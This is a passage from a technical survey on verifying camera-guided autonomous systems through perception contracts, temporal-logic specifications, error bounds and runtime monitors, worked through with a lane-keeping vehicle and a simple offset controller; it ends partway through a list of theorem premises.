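# Perception contracts and the verification of systems whose propositions come from learned perception

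## How a formal guarantee comes to depend on a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, such as that an autonomous vehicle never leaves its lane. Control engineers have long known how to prove statements of this kind, provided the steering program has the vehicle's true position. A vehicle that steers by camera has only an estimate of its position, which a neural network computes from images. The estimate is sometimes wrong, and the errors depend on the weather, the light and the road surface.

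Perception contracts and related methods are attempts to prove something useful nonetheless. A perception contract is, roughly, a limit on the network's errors that is tight enough to keep the vehicle safe. The literature is young. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) presented the first method, to their knowledge, that verifies such a system by replacing its image-processing network with a simpler model. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) developed the theory of contracts, and *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed related approaches.

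### The closed loop

Mitra and colleagues divide a camera-guided system into four parts. The sensor turns the state of the vehicle and its surroundings into an image. The perception module, which is the neural network and the code around it, turns the image into estimates of the state. The controller computes a command from the estimates, and the dynamics determine how the vehicle moves in response. The camera then takes the next image and the cycle repeats, so engineers call the system a closed loop.

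Write x for the state, e for the environment (light, weather, road markings) and x' for the state one time step later. The whole loop is then

x' = f(x, g(h(x, e)))

where f stands for the dynamics, g for the controller, and h for the camera and the perception module together. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use this form. Hsieh and colleagues write the sensor as a separate function s, which gives f(x, g(h(s(x, e)))). Both groups hold e fixed for the length of a run. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead draw a fresh e at every step from an unknown probability distribution.

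The running example here is the lane-tracking system that Astorga and colleagues studied in simulation, an electric vehicle on a straight lane 4 metres wide. Let y be its distance from the centre line in metres, positive to the left, and θ the angle between its heading and the lane in radians. The vehicle must keep |y| at or below 2. With steering angle δ, a textbook model of the motion is

y' = y + v · sin(θ + δ) · Δt

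θ' = θ + (v / b) · sin(δ) · Δt

with speed v = 2.8 metres per second, time step Δt = 0.05 seconds and wheelbase b = 1.75 metres. The steering rule, a standard one known as the Stanley controller, is

δ = −(θ̂ + arctan(0.45 · ŷ / v))

with a cut-off at 0.61 radians (35 degrees) on either side. The hats mark estimates. They come from LaneNet, a network that takes a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels and picks out the pixels belonging to lane markings. Further code fits curves to those pixels, projects them into a bird's-eye view and reads off ŷ and θ̂.

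The controller and the dynamics fit on three lines and can be handled in a proof. The rest of the loop starts from an image of nearly 400,000 numbers. Hsieh and colleagues say it makes no sense to prove anything about the sensor function, because nobody knows all the environmental parameters or exactly how they affect the image.

### Specifications over time

An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no statement about the current state. For the vehicle, let *in_lane* mean |y| ≤ 2, let *centred* mean |y| ≤ 0.2, and let *slow* mean the speed v is below 3 metres per second. The labelling function L maps each state x to the set of atomic propositions that hold in it. For example, at y = 1.9 and v = 2.8, L(x) = {*in_lane*, *slow*}. L therefore turns a run of the vehicle into a sequence of such sets.

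A temporal specification is a formula about that sequence. It combines atomic propositions with operators for time, of which three do most of the work:

- G p, "always p": p holds now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

Lane keeping is written G *in_lane*, which requires the vehicle to always stay in its lane. The formula F *centred* requires the vehicle to reach the middle of the lane at some point, and *slow* U *centred* requires it to stay slow until it gets there. "Always" can be expressed using "eventually", since G p holds exactly when the negation of p never occurs. Mitra and colleagues use this to state the requirement for an aeroplane taxiing by camera, asking for the probability that it eventually strays too far from the centre line.

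G *in_lane* is a safety property, meaning that it forbids something. Any violation happens at a definite moment, and the run up to that moment is a complete counterexample. F *centred* is a liveness property, meaning that it requires something to happen. No finite run can refute it, because the vehicle might still reach the middle later. The until formula contains a requirement of each kind. A requirement for progress can sometimes be turned into a safety property. Astorga and colleagues require that a vehicle well away from the centre line be closer to it one step later, and they make this a safety property by storing the previous position as part of the state.

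There are two standard ways to prove a safety property. One can compute reachable sets, each guaranteed to contain every state the system can be in at a given time, and check that none of them touches the unsafe states. Or one can look for an invariant, a set of states that contains the initial states and that the system never leaves. If every state in the invariant is safe, the property follows for all time. To check "never leaves" directly one would have to follow every run forever, so verifiers usually look for an inductive invariant: a set that contains the initial states and from which a single step always leads back into the set. (The "control invariant set" of Miao and colleagues is a weaker thing. It requires only that some command would keep the system inside, and the controller actually installed may issue a different one.)

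Assuming for now that the estimates are exact, a vehicle that starts in the set of states with |y| ≤ 2 and |θ| ≤ 0.49 stays in it. Substituting the steering rule into the first equation of motion cancels the heading, and θ + δ becomes −arctan(0.45 · y / v). This has the opposite sign to y, so every step brings the vehicle closer to the centre line. A similar calculation shows that the heading stays within its limit, and both results hold even with the steering cut-off. The set is therefore an inductive invariant, which proves G *in_lane* for any start inside it.

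The proof uses the perception module only where it replaces ŷ with y and θ̂ with θ. Without that replacement, the one-step check would need a formula for h, and there isn't one.

### True of the vehicle, or true of its estimates

Because a network supplies the estimates, Peper and colleagues define an execution as a pair of trajectories, one of true states and one of estimated states. One can apply the labelling function to either trajectory, so the same formula has two meanings. Over the true states, G *in_lane* is the requirement that people in and around the vehicle care about, and over the estimates it is a condition that the vehicle's own software can check while driving.

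The readings can quickly diverge. Suppose the vehicle starts inside the invariant just described, 1.90 metres left of the centre line and pointing 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to the left, and the perception module reports at every step that it is centred and aligned (ŷ = 0 and θ̂ = 0). The controller then commands no steering, and the vehicle drifts about 2.8 centimetres to the left per step.

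| Step | True distance (m) | Estimated distance (m) | *in_lane*, true state | *in_lane*, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.00 | holds | holds |
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.00 | holds | holds |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.00 | holds | holds |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.00 | holds | holds |
| 4 | 2.01 | 0.00 | fails | holds |

The vehicle is out of its lane after a fifth of a second, but the estimates satisfy G *in_lane* throughout and F *centred* from the first step. With exact estimates, the steering command would have been about half a radian to the right, and the vehicle would have been at 1.86 metres after one step. The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the vehicle is at 1.5 metres but the estimate is 2.3, the estimate violates the specification although the true position does not.

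The numbers in the table are invented, but Astorga and colleagues observed this kind of failure in simulation. LaneNet often failed when the vehicle was at the edge of the road with its camera facing away from the middle of the lane, and the controller then steered the vehicle off the road. In this closed loop, the controller acts on the false estimate, so the error affects the vehicle's later states and the images used for the next estimates. In the example, each step takes the vehicle further into the region where LaneNet is least accurate.

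### Why verifying the network is not enough

Tools exist for verifying the network itself, but they need a property to check, and it is hard to say what that property should be. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) asks how one could specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Defining a pedestrian by body parts does not help, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out, because nobody can specify "leg" or "torso" either. *CAMUS* (2019) gives the statement one would like to certify, that the vehicle detects and avoids every pedestrian in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle. Formalizing that statement would require defining which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Lane keeping presents the same difficulty, because there is no formal definition of the images that a camera can take from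 1.9 metres left of the centre line.

Most work on verifying networks has therefore settled on a property that needs no such definition. This is local robustness, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines for classifiers in the usual way. For a network N, an image p and a small radius ε, it requires that

N(p') = N(p) for every image p' within distance ε of p

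Both sides of this equation are outputs of the network, and the equation does not include the true answer. If the perception module wrongly outputs ŷ = 0 for a vehicle at the edge of its lane, a proof of robustness for that image shows that a little sensor noise will not change the output.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks used in an annual competition of verification tools. For image networks, most of these concern small changes to chosen images. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters and alters anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Another uses a cut-down object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels and requires that at least one bounding box still identify the same object after the perturbation. A third contains two small vision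 transformers that classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and proving robustness around selected images does not improve that accuracy.

One approach is to start from labelled images and require the network to give the right answer for every image whose pixels differ only slightly from one of them. A proof of this establishes correctness only very close to the labelled images, and the changes a vehicle meets on the road are mostly larger than that. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that limits on pixel changes miss the simple structure of many real effects. For example, moving a camera ten centimetres sideways can greatly change pixels all over the image, although a single number describes the movement.

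Even a valid and far-reaching property of the network may be the wrong one for verifying the vehicle. Mitra and colleagues describe a 2018 white paper on finding regions of the input space where a network behaves predictably and proving input-output properties for those regions. These properties are guaranteed to hold but may be too weak to establish that the system is safe. The required property can also be stronger than safety needs. Hsieh and colleagues note that because the physical world changes smoothly, a vehicle can recover from an occasional misclassification that would defeat a proof about the network alone.

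### Bounding the error, then proving the rest

Seshia and colleagues suggested writing a specification for the whole system instead of for the network. A requirement such as "stay at least this far from every object" is easy to make precise and does not mention machine learning. But a proof about the whole system still has to account for the network. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes the practical workaround of approximating the perception module, which moves the problem from the space of images to the much smaller space of states.

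This approach uses assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard method for verifying large systems in pieces. One states an assumption about a component, proves that the rest of the system is safe under that assumption, and separately establishes that the component satisfies it. Here the assumption is a bound on the difference between the perception module's estimate and the actual value (the ground truth). Mitra and colleagues use "correctness" for the claim that the system is safe whenever the bound holds, and "conformance" for the claim that the module's estimates stay within the bound.

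The lane example shows how unequal the two tasks are. Suppose ŷ is never off by more than 0.5 metres and θ̂ never by more than 0.1 radians. A vehicle can leave the lane on the left in one 14-centimetre step only if y is between 1.86 and 2. Its estimated distance is then at least 1.36 metres, so the arctan term of the steering rule contributes at least 0.21 radians to the right. The heading error can reduce this by at most 0.1, so the vehicle still moves inwards. The same argument works at the right edge, and the heading again stays below 0.49. The old invariant therefore still holds with errors of this size, and a few lines of trigonometry are enough to prove correctness. The proof does not cover the run in the table because its errors, at least 1.9 metres and 0.2 radians, are well outside the bound.

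Conformance is then the claim that the network's errors stay below 0.5 metres and 0.1 radians in every state of the invariant and every environment the vehicle may meet. According to Astorga and colleagues, nobody can prove this formally because no formal specification links images to ground truth. They propose extensive testing instead, with images from the field and synthetic images of rare events. Peper and colleagues add that a change of environment can invalidate the assumption after deployment, and the proof of correctness provides no way to detect this.

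The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the bound. Some fit a set of permitted errors to labelled data, and others turn measured error rates into a probabilistic model. A third group uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses it to compute sets of estimates that include the actual state with a chosen probability. A fourth group models the camera, through geometry or a trained image generator, so that a verifier can start from states instead of images.

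## How perception errors change the verdict on a temporal specification

Only some wrong estimates reverse the verdict on a specification. This is easiest to see with a detector, which here means a perception module that reports an atomic proposition as true or false. A detector can report a false proposition as true (a false positive) or a true one as false (a false negative).

### Which mistake is dangerous

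Suppose a delivery robot must satisfy G ¬*obstacle* (nothing ever stands in its way) and F *goal* (it eventually reaches the delivery point). If the detector misses an obstacle, the estimated run satisfies G ¬*obstacle* although the true run violates it. If the detector reports an obstacle that is not there, the robot stops unnecessarily. For F *goal*, a false detection is the more serious error because it makes an unfinished task look finished, while a missed detection usually only delays the robot.

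Whether a false positive or a false negative can hide a violation depends on how many negations the proposition is under, reading "p implies q" as "¬p or q". If the number is even, changing the proposition from false to true at some step can never make a satisfied formula fail, because making an operand of "and", "or", G, F or U true at more steps never makes a true result false. Only a false positive can therefore hide a violation. An odd number reverses the effect, so only a false negative can. In G(*pedestrian* → *slow*), *pedestrian* is under one negation and *slow* is under none, so a violation can be hidden by a missed pedestrian or a false report that the vehicle is slow.

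This matters when engineers tune a detector, since lowering the detection threshold usually reduces false negatives but adds false positives. For some formulas, either error can hide a violation, so the formula doesn't determine which way to tune. One example is the requirement to brake if and only if a pedestrian is ahead, in which *pedestrian* appears under both even and odd numbers of negations. A false alarm can also cause harm, for example when a car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it, but that harm affects the verdict only if another formula forbids it.

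### Numerical predicates and the margin

Many propositions compare a number with a limit. For the lane-keeping vehicle, *in_lane* holds when 2 − |y| is at least zero. Signal temporal logic builds its formulas from predicates of this form, h(x) ≥ 0, and assigns every formula a number called its robustness, ρ. The rules for a finite run are:

- The robustness of a predicate at a given step is h(x) at that step.
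- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ and ψ) is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ), and ρ(φ or ψ) is the larger.
- ρ(G φ) is the smallest value of ρ(φ) from now on, and ρ(F φ) is the largest.
- For φ U ψ, take at each step the smaller of ρ(ψ) there and the lowest value of ρ(φ) before it. The robustness is the largest of these results.

A formula holds if its robustness ρ is positive and fails if ρ is negative. The robustness of G *in_lane* is the vehicle's smallest distance from the edge of its lane during the run.

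Now suppose that every predicate value computed from the estimates lies within ε of the true value at every step. Then the robustness computed from the estimates, ρ̂, also lies within ε of the true robustness. To see this, take two lists of numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ whose matching entries differ by at most ε, and let bⱼ be the smallest entry of the second list. Then

min a ≤ aⱼ ≤ bⱼ + ε = min b + ε

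and swapping the lists gives min b ≤ min a + ε. The two minima therefore differ by at most ε. The same argument works for maxima, and a change of sign leaves a difference as large as it was. The rules for robustness use only these operations, so the error stays within ε at every level of the formula. It follows that if ρ̂ > ε, then ρ > 0 and the true run satisfies the specification.

For example, suppose the position estimate is off by at most 0.5 metres. If the estimates never put the vehicle more than 1.4 metres from the centre line, ρ̂ is at least 0.6 and the true robustness is at least 0.1, so the vehicle stayed in its lane. If the estimates reach 1.7 metres, ρ̂ is 0.3 and the true robustness lies anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8, so we can't tell whether the vehicle stayed in its lane.

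The result does not weaken as the run or the formula gets longer, but its premise becomes harder to meet because one bad frame is enough to violate it. F formulas are especially vulnerable because their robustness is the largest value in the run, which may well come from the frame where perception error raises the value most.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, prove the same bound for a version of the logic that looks back over a fixed stretch of the past. They also tighten it by showing that only errors in predicates the formula contains can matter, and that in a formula without negations, only overestimates can make a violated specification look satisfied. The second result extends the rule about negations to numerical values.

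ε bounds the error in the predicate, which can be much larger than the error in the state. Suppose a vehicle estimates the distance to an obstacle as 10 metres, give or take 1, and its closing speed as 2 metres per second, give or take 1. The estimated time to collision is 5 seconds, but the true time could be anywhere between 3 and 11 seconds. For a question like "is this a pedestrian?" there may be no suitable quantity whose error ε could bound, since a network's confidence of 0.9 is not a distance from anything in the world.

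### Verdicts with a third value

A monitor can also report that a case is undecided. It replaces each predicate value with the interval from ĥ − ε to ĥ + ε and applies the robustness rules to both ends, swapping them at each negation. The specification holds if the resulting interval lies above zero and fails if it lies below zero. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown". *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) computes similar intervals because the run is unfinished and later steps could still change the result. Waiting can resolve that uncertainty, but not uncertainty about a past frame that the perception module could not interpret.

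In *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors*, Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues (2020) build the third value into the detector itself, which outputs true, false or unknown. They combine these outputs so that the result is true or false whenever the known values determine it. For instance, "unknown and false" is false because a conjunction with one false part is false. G p is then false after one "false" reading and true only if every reading is "true".

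A monitor still needs a rule for what an unknown reading counts as. Ruchkin and colleagues study an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar and has to surface if it loses the pipeline. In their monitor, an unknown reading at the start counts as losing sight of the pipeline, but the alarm then goes off only if every reading in the next d seconds is a definite "not visible".

Interval verdicts are safe but often needlessly vague. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) give the simplest example in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*. If x lies between −10 and 10, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −20 and 20 rather than at zero, because it treats the two terms as independent. Their method gives each source of error its own symbol, so that equal errors cancel.

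This makes a difference when a sensor has a constant offset as well as fresh noise in every measurement, which is the error model that Finkbeiner and colleagues take from an ISO standard. Suppose the lane camera has an unknown but fixed offset of up to 0.4 metres and noise of up to 0.1 metres. It first places the vehicle 2.2 metres left of the centre line, and later 2.2 metres right. Each reading alone is compatible with the vehicle being within its 2-metre limit, so the interval verdict is "unknown". But the vehicle can have been within the limit at the first reading only if the offset is at least 0.1 metres to the left, and at the second only if it is at least 0.1 metres to the right. A fixed offset cannot be both, so the vehicle exceeded the limit at least once.

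Finkbeiner and colleagues show the same effect with a warehouse robot. Their online monitor raises an alarm when at least 65 per cent of the range of possible positions lies beyond a boundary, and it raised none during the example run. Their offline algorithm checks whether any single path without a violation could fit all the measurements, and it proved that none could. They accept the monitor's lower accuracy online because exact reasoning about a shared offset would require storing the equations for all earlier steps. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) applies the same error model to time stamps, with a constant delay plus jitter.

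### From one frame to a whole run

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy per frame, but a temporal specification concerns a run. Suppose a detector is wrong in 1 per cent of frames and a run has 100 frames. The probability of at least one error depends on how the errors fall:

| Pattern of errors | Chance of at least one error in 100 frames |
|---|---|
| Either every frame is wrong or none is | 1% |
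| Errors fill independent blocks of ten frames | 9.6% |
| Frames are independent | 63% |
| No run ever has more than one error | 100% |

The third figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. All four rows have the same per-frame accuracy, so per-frame accuracy alone cannot determine the risk of a run.

The union bound is the standard way to avoid assumptions about dependence. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances for the single frames. Here that sum is 100 times 1 per cent, or 100 per cent, so the bound is uninformative. A bound of 1 per cent would require the detector to be wrong in at most one frame in 10,000. The lane-keeping vehicle takes 20 steps per second, so 100 frames last five seconds. Over an hour, or 72,000 frames, the same 1 per cent bound would require an error rate of about 1.4 in ten million.

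Hoxha and colleagues measured how conservative the union bound is in a simulated crossroads with pedestrians. Their monitors had to certify from images, with 90 per cent confidence, that the space in front of a robot had been clear over a recent window. The requirement held at every time step in the test. A monitor using the union bound needed a safety margin of 1.36 for the shortest window and 6.68 for one reaching back 16 steps, for which it certified only 36 per cent of time steps. A network trained to predict the worst value over the window directly needed a margin of 0.56 for the longer window and certified 87 per cent. These guarantees apply to one randomly chosen time in a run. For a guarantee covering the whole run, the network's margin rose to 5.61 and it certified only 36.5 per cent of time steps.

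Assuming that perception errors are independent across frames can overstate or understate the risk of a wrong verdict, depending on the specification. A single false sighting of the goal makes F *goal* appear satisfied, so with 1 per cent false positives the risk over 100 frames is 63 per cent if errors are independent and 1 per cent if they coincide. An obstacle that stays in view for ten frames goes undetected only if perception misses it in all ten. With 1 per cent false negatives, that risk is 10⁻²⁰ if errors are independent and 1 per cent if they coincide. Camera errors tend to persist while the view and the light stay the same, so the understated risk of missing an obstacle is the greater concern.

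The pipeline monitor of Ruchkin and colleagues shows how to calculate a monitor's error rate from its detector's. When the pipeline really is out of view, let p be the chance that the detector reports it as visible and u the chance that it answers "unknown". The alarm needs a first reading other than "visible", which has probability 1 − p, and then d definite readings of "not visible", each with probability 1 − p − u. If errors are independent once the ground truth is given, the chance that the monitor misses a real loss is

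1 − (1 − p)(1 − p − u)ᵈ

For a ten-second window and a detector with p = 0.1 and u = 0, Ruchkin and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.651, which falls to 0.096 if p drops to 0.01. (These values correspond to ten readings, but the formula uses eleven, which gives 0.686 and 0.105.) The result was worse than they expected, and they suggest improving the detector or changing the definition of a loss, for example to two "not visible" readings out of three.

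Calculating the monitor's miss rate avoids the wait for rare events. Losses of the pipeline are uncommon, but every detector reading supplies data. In 73 simulated missions, the calculated miss rates had a root-mean-square error of 0.015 relative to the exact rates across all window lengths, compared with 0.013 for counting the monitor's misses. However, with little data, the calculation was more accurate than counting.

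Ruchkin and colleagues then made the noise depend on the detector's previous five answers, against their own assumption. At the strongest settings the calculated miss rate was more than 0.1 above the counted one. They regard this as a conservative error, and for these misses it is, because a single wrong reading is enough to cause one. A false alarm can require a whole series of wrong readings, and there the same assumption would make the risk look too small. (One can drop the assumption by using a Markov model, in which the chance of an error depends on earlier errors.)

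Another approach writes probability into the specification. Jha and Raman (2016), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Autonomous Vehicle Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, introduced chance-constrained temporal logic for this purpose. Its basic statements have the form

Pr(a · x + b ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where a and b describe one side of a perceived obstacle. They are Gaussian random variables, because the perception module is unsure where that side is. The temporal operators remain as before. Jha and Raman argue that perception gathers information about a particular instant, so uncertainty belongs in statements about an instant. They translate the specification into an optimization problem whose solution is a safe plan. Jha, Raman and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, added a way of distributing the permitted risk that yields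 cheaper plans without more risk overall. Sadigh and Kapoor (2016), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, started from a similar difficulty: if a learned classifier identifies the obstacles, the safety property itself depends on the classifier.

Placing the probability inside the temporal operator does not solve the problem of long runs. The formula G[Pr(*no collision*) ≥ 0.99] limits the risk at each step to 1 per cent, which over 100 steps is compatible with every row of the table above. Jha and Raman use the union bound to divide δ among the sides of the obstacles at one instant, not among the steps of a run.

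Chance constraints also implicitly have a third value, because a statement and its opposite can both be false. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the perception module gives the path an even chance of being clear. Then "clear with probability at least 0.9" and "blocked with probability at least 0.9" are both false. This contradicts a theorem stated by Jha and Raman, which says that whenever δ is below 0.5, one such statement is false if and only if the other is true. If the second statement is true, the first must be false, but the first can be false without the second being true.

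### Requirements on the detector's own output

An error rate also leaves out what kind of mistakes a detector makes in succession. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) recount the 2018 accident in Tempe involving an Uber test vehicle. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path because its perception system failed to assign a consistent class. They propose requiring that every new object receive a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. A detection network violates this requirement on a short sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, when it labels the same road user a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the third.

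Ordinary temporal logic cannot conveniently state such a requirement, because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Timed quality temporal logic, which Dokhanchi and colleagues published in 2018, adds the phrases "for every object in this frame" and "for some object", and lets a formula refer to an object's class and the detector's confidence. It cannot compare regions of the image. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added such comparisons in their spatio-temporal perception logic, which can require a car's bounding boxes to overlap from one frame to the next, so that cars do not jump across the image. Checking formulas in the full language can take a great deal of computation, so they identify a fragment that an offline monitor can check in polynomial time.

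These formulas are about estimates, so engineers can often check them without ground truth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated the labels of public datasets as if a detector had produced them, and found inconsistencies there too. However, a detector that consistently labels every cyclist a pedestrian is wrong but still satisfies the requirement of a stable class.

Later work has mostly extended where and how such checks run. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks formulas in a spatial extension of timed quality temporal logic while a simulated vehicle drives. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) replaces temporal formulas with regular expressions, which describe patterns in sequences.

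In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do without a separate detector, which they consider brittle and hard to extend to new concepts. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding (a list of numbers), and a predicate holds if that embedding is close enough to those of some reference images. In their example, the predicate "object not grasped" holds when the distance is at most 0.409. Over four frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427, so the robustness of "always not grasped" is about −0.02 and the monitor reports a violation.

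Such a formula has a numerical margin, but the ε argument does not carry over easily because the margin is a distance between embeddings. Nothing in the world corresponds to the "true" distance, so there is no error to bound. Kapoor and colleagues instead test their verdicts against verdicts computed from the actual state of the scene, which does not prove that their verdicts are correct in general.

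### Errors that persist and errors that the controller acts on

Systems with a task in several stages often track their progress with an automaton, a small machine that changes state when it receives certain labels. For "visit A, then B", or F(*A* and F *B*), the automaton waits for A, then waits for B, and then is done. Here a single false sighting of A occurs in the second step:

| Step | True place | Reported place | True progress | Tracked progress |
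|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corridor | corridor | waiting for A | waiting for A |
| 2 | corridor | A | waiting for A | waiting for B |
| 3 | corridor | corridor | waiting for A | waiting for B |
| 4 | B | B | waiting for A | done |

The detector is right again from step 3, but the tracked progress stays wrong because the automaton has no transition back. In contrast, the steering rule in the lane example computes each command from the latest estimate alone, so an error in one frame corrupts only one command.

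A common precaution is to let the automaton advance only after three sightings in a row. With 1 per cent false positives and independent frames, this lowers the chance of a false advance in 100 frames from 63 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. If the errors are fully correlated, so that either every frame is wrong or none is, the chance is 1 per cent with or without the precaution. The precaution also makes real visits easier to miss. With 1 per cent false negatives, again independent, the automaton has about a 3 per cent chance of missing a visit to A that lasts exactly three frames.

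When landmarks do not move, a planner can address the uncertainty in advance. In *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues plan multi-robot missions on maps with uncertain landmark positions and classes, using formulas that a finite run can satisfy.

In the table, the robot's route did not depend on the tracked progress, so the false label misled only an observer, and anyone who later obtained the true positions could correct the verdict. If a controller uses the automaton to choose the next destination, the false label at step 2 sends the robot to B and it never visits A. A monitor can also switch between observing a system and influencing its behavior. The pipeline monitor, for example, only observes until its alarm goes off, and then the vehicle surfaces and a ship has to collect it.

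Once the controller acts on the estimates, the error rate may depend on the controller. Ruchkin and colleagues expect their detector's error rates to stay the same if someone installs a better controller, since they measure the rates separately for "pipeline visible" and "pipeline not visible". This holds only if the controller influences nothing else that affects the errors. LaneNet, the lane-detection network, was much worse at the edge of the road. If its error rate were 0.1 per cent near the centre and 20 per cent at the edge, the average would be 0.3 per cent under a controller that spends 1 per cent of its time at the edge, and 2.1 per cent under one that spends 10 per cent there.

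The ε argument remains valid in the closed loop because it compares true and estimated values along the run that took place. But it requires the perceived margin of that run, which is available only after the vehicle has driven. A proof made in advance has to cover every run that errors of size ε could produce, taking into account how the controller responds to each false estimate.

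## What a perception contract is and what it proves

A perception contract specifies which estimates are permitted in each true state. With an inductive invariant, checking a single step is enough to cover every run in advance, without listing the possible sequences of errors. If no permitted estimate can make the controller drive the system out of the invariant in one step, no sequence of permitted estimates can either.

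### The two conditions

As before, x is the true state, e the environment, f the dynamics, g the controller, and h the camera and perception module together. Let R be a set of safe states that contains the initial states, and let E be the environments in which the system should be safe. A contract is a map M that assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Miao and colleagues define it by two conditions:

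- Conformance: for every x in R and every e in E, the estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every x in R and every estimate x̂ in M(x), the next state f(x, g(x̂)) lies in R.

Conformance concerns only the camera and the perception module, while correctness concerns only the controller and the dynamics. Enlarging the sets M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Refining Perception Contracts* that any module will conform if the sets are large enough, but the contract may then be useless for proving anything about the system.

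For a given R there is a largest correct contract,

M*(x) = {x̂ : f(x, g(x̂)) is in R}

and every other correct contract lies inside it. Astorga and colleagues write a contract as a relation PC(gt, gte) between the ground truth gt and the estimate gte. This is the same object in another notation, since PC(x, x̂) holds exactly when x̂ is in M(x). They point out that the largest contract may be too complicated to write down in any logic that a solver can handle. In practice one therefore looks for a simpler contract inside M* that still contains the module's actual estimates.

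Their version also covers variables that the perception module does not estimate, such as the vehicle's speed or the wetness of the road. The contract permits an estimate only if it is safe for all values of these variables that the invariant allows. In one of their simulations, the vehicle was in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet found only two, so the vehicle kept its heading instead of steering right. This preserved the invariant at low speed but would not have at a higher speed, so the contract rejects the estimate even when the vehicle is driving slowly.

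M(x) does not have to contain the correct value. If a camera is slightly askew and every position estimate is 0.3 metres too far to the left, a small interval around the shifted value can still be a good contract. Li and colleagues represent M(x) as a ball and fit its centre to the module's estimates instead of fixing it at the true value.

### A worked example

Take a vehicle whose only state is its offset d from the centre line in metres, and let v be the perception error (not the speed, as it was earlier). The perception module reports d + v, and the controller removes half of the reported offset in each step:

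d' = d − 0.5(d + v) = 0.5(d − v)

The vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre line, so R is the set |d| ≤ 1. The next offset is in R exactly when |d − v| ≤ 2, which gives the largest correct contract:

d − 2 ≤ v ≤ d + 2

At the centre, errors of up to 2 metres in either direction are harmless. At the edge d = 1, the error can range from −1 to 3, which gives estimates from 0 to 4. An estimate of 0 leaves the vehicle where it is, and an estimate of 4 moves it to the opposite edge. A negative estimate wrongly places the vehicle on the other side of the centre line, so the controller steers it out of its lane.

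A uniform error bound would have to work at both edges. The error may not fall below −1 at d = 1 or rise above 1 at d = −1, so the largest symmetric bound is ±1. This bound excludes some safe perception modules. For example, a module that always reports 2.5 times the true offset is wrong by 1.5 metres at the edge, but it satisfies the contract. It even brings the vehicle back faster than exact estimates would, because it makes d' equal to −0.25d instead of 0.5d.

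The permitted errors also depend on the controller. If the controller removes a quarter of the reported offset per step, the contract allows errors of ±4 at the centre and −1 to 7 at the edge. If it removes the whole reported offset, the limits are ±1 everywhere, so a uniform bound is no stricter than one that varies with position. We can therefore infer little from one controller's contract about whether the same perception module is good enough for another controller.

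### The theorem and its proof

The initial state is in R. If a state x is in R, the estimate is in M(x) by conformance, so the next state is in R by correctness. By induction, every later state is also in R.

Astorga and colleagues prove a more careful version, because f is only a model of how the real world behaves. In their setting the environment (which includes the vehicle's body) and the controller take turns. Their theorem has four premises:

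- The controller has an inductive invariant Inv when it works with a model of the environment and perfect perception, and every state in Inv is safe.
- The model simulates the real environment. This means that one can pair real states with model states so that partners agree on all the variables that perception estimates, every real initial state has a partner, and the model can match any move the real environment makes, ending in a partner of the new real state.
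- PC is a contract for Inv: in any state in Inv, a controller that acts on a permitted estimate keeps the system in Inv.
- In every state that the real system can reach, the perception module's estimate satisfies PC.

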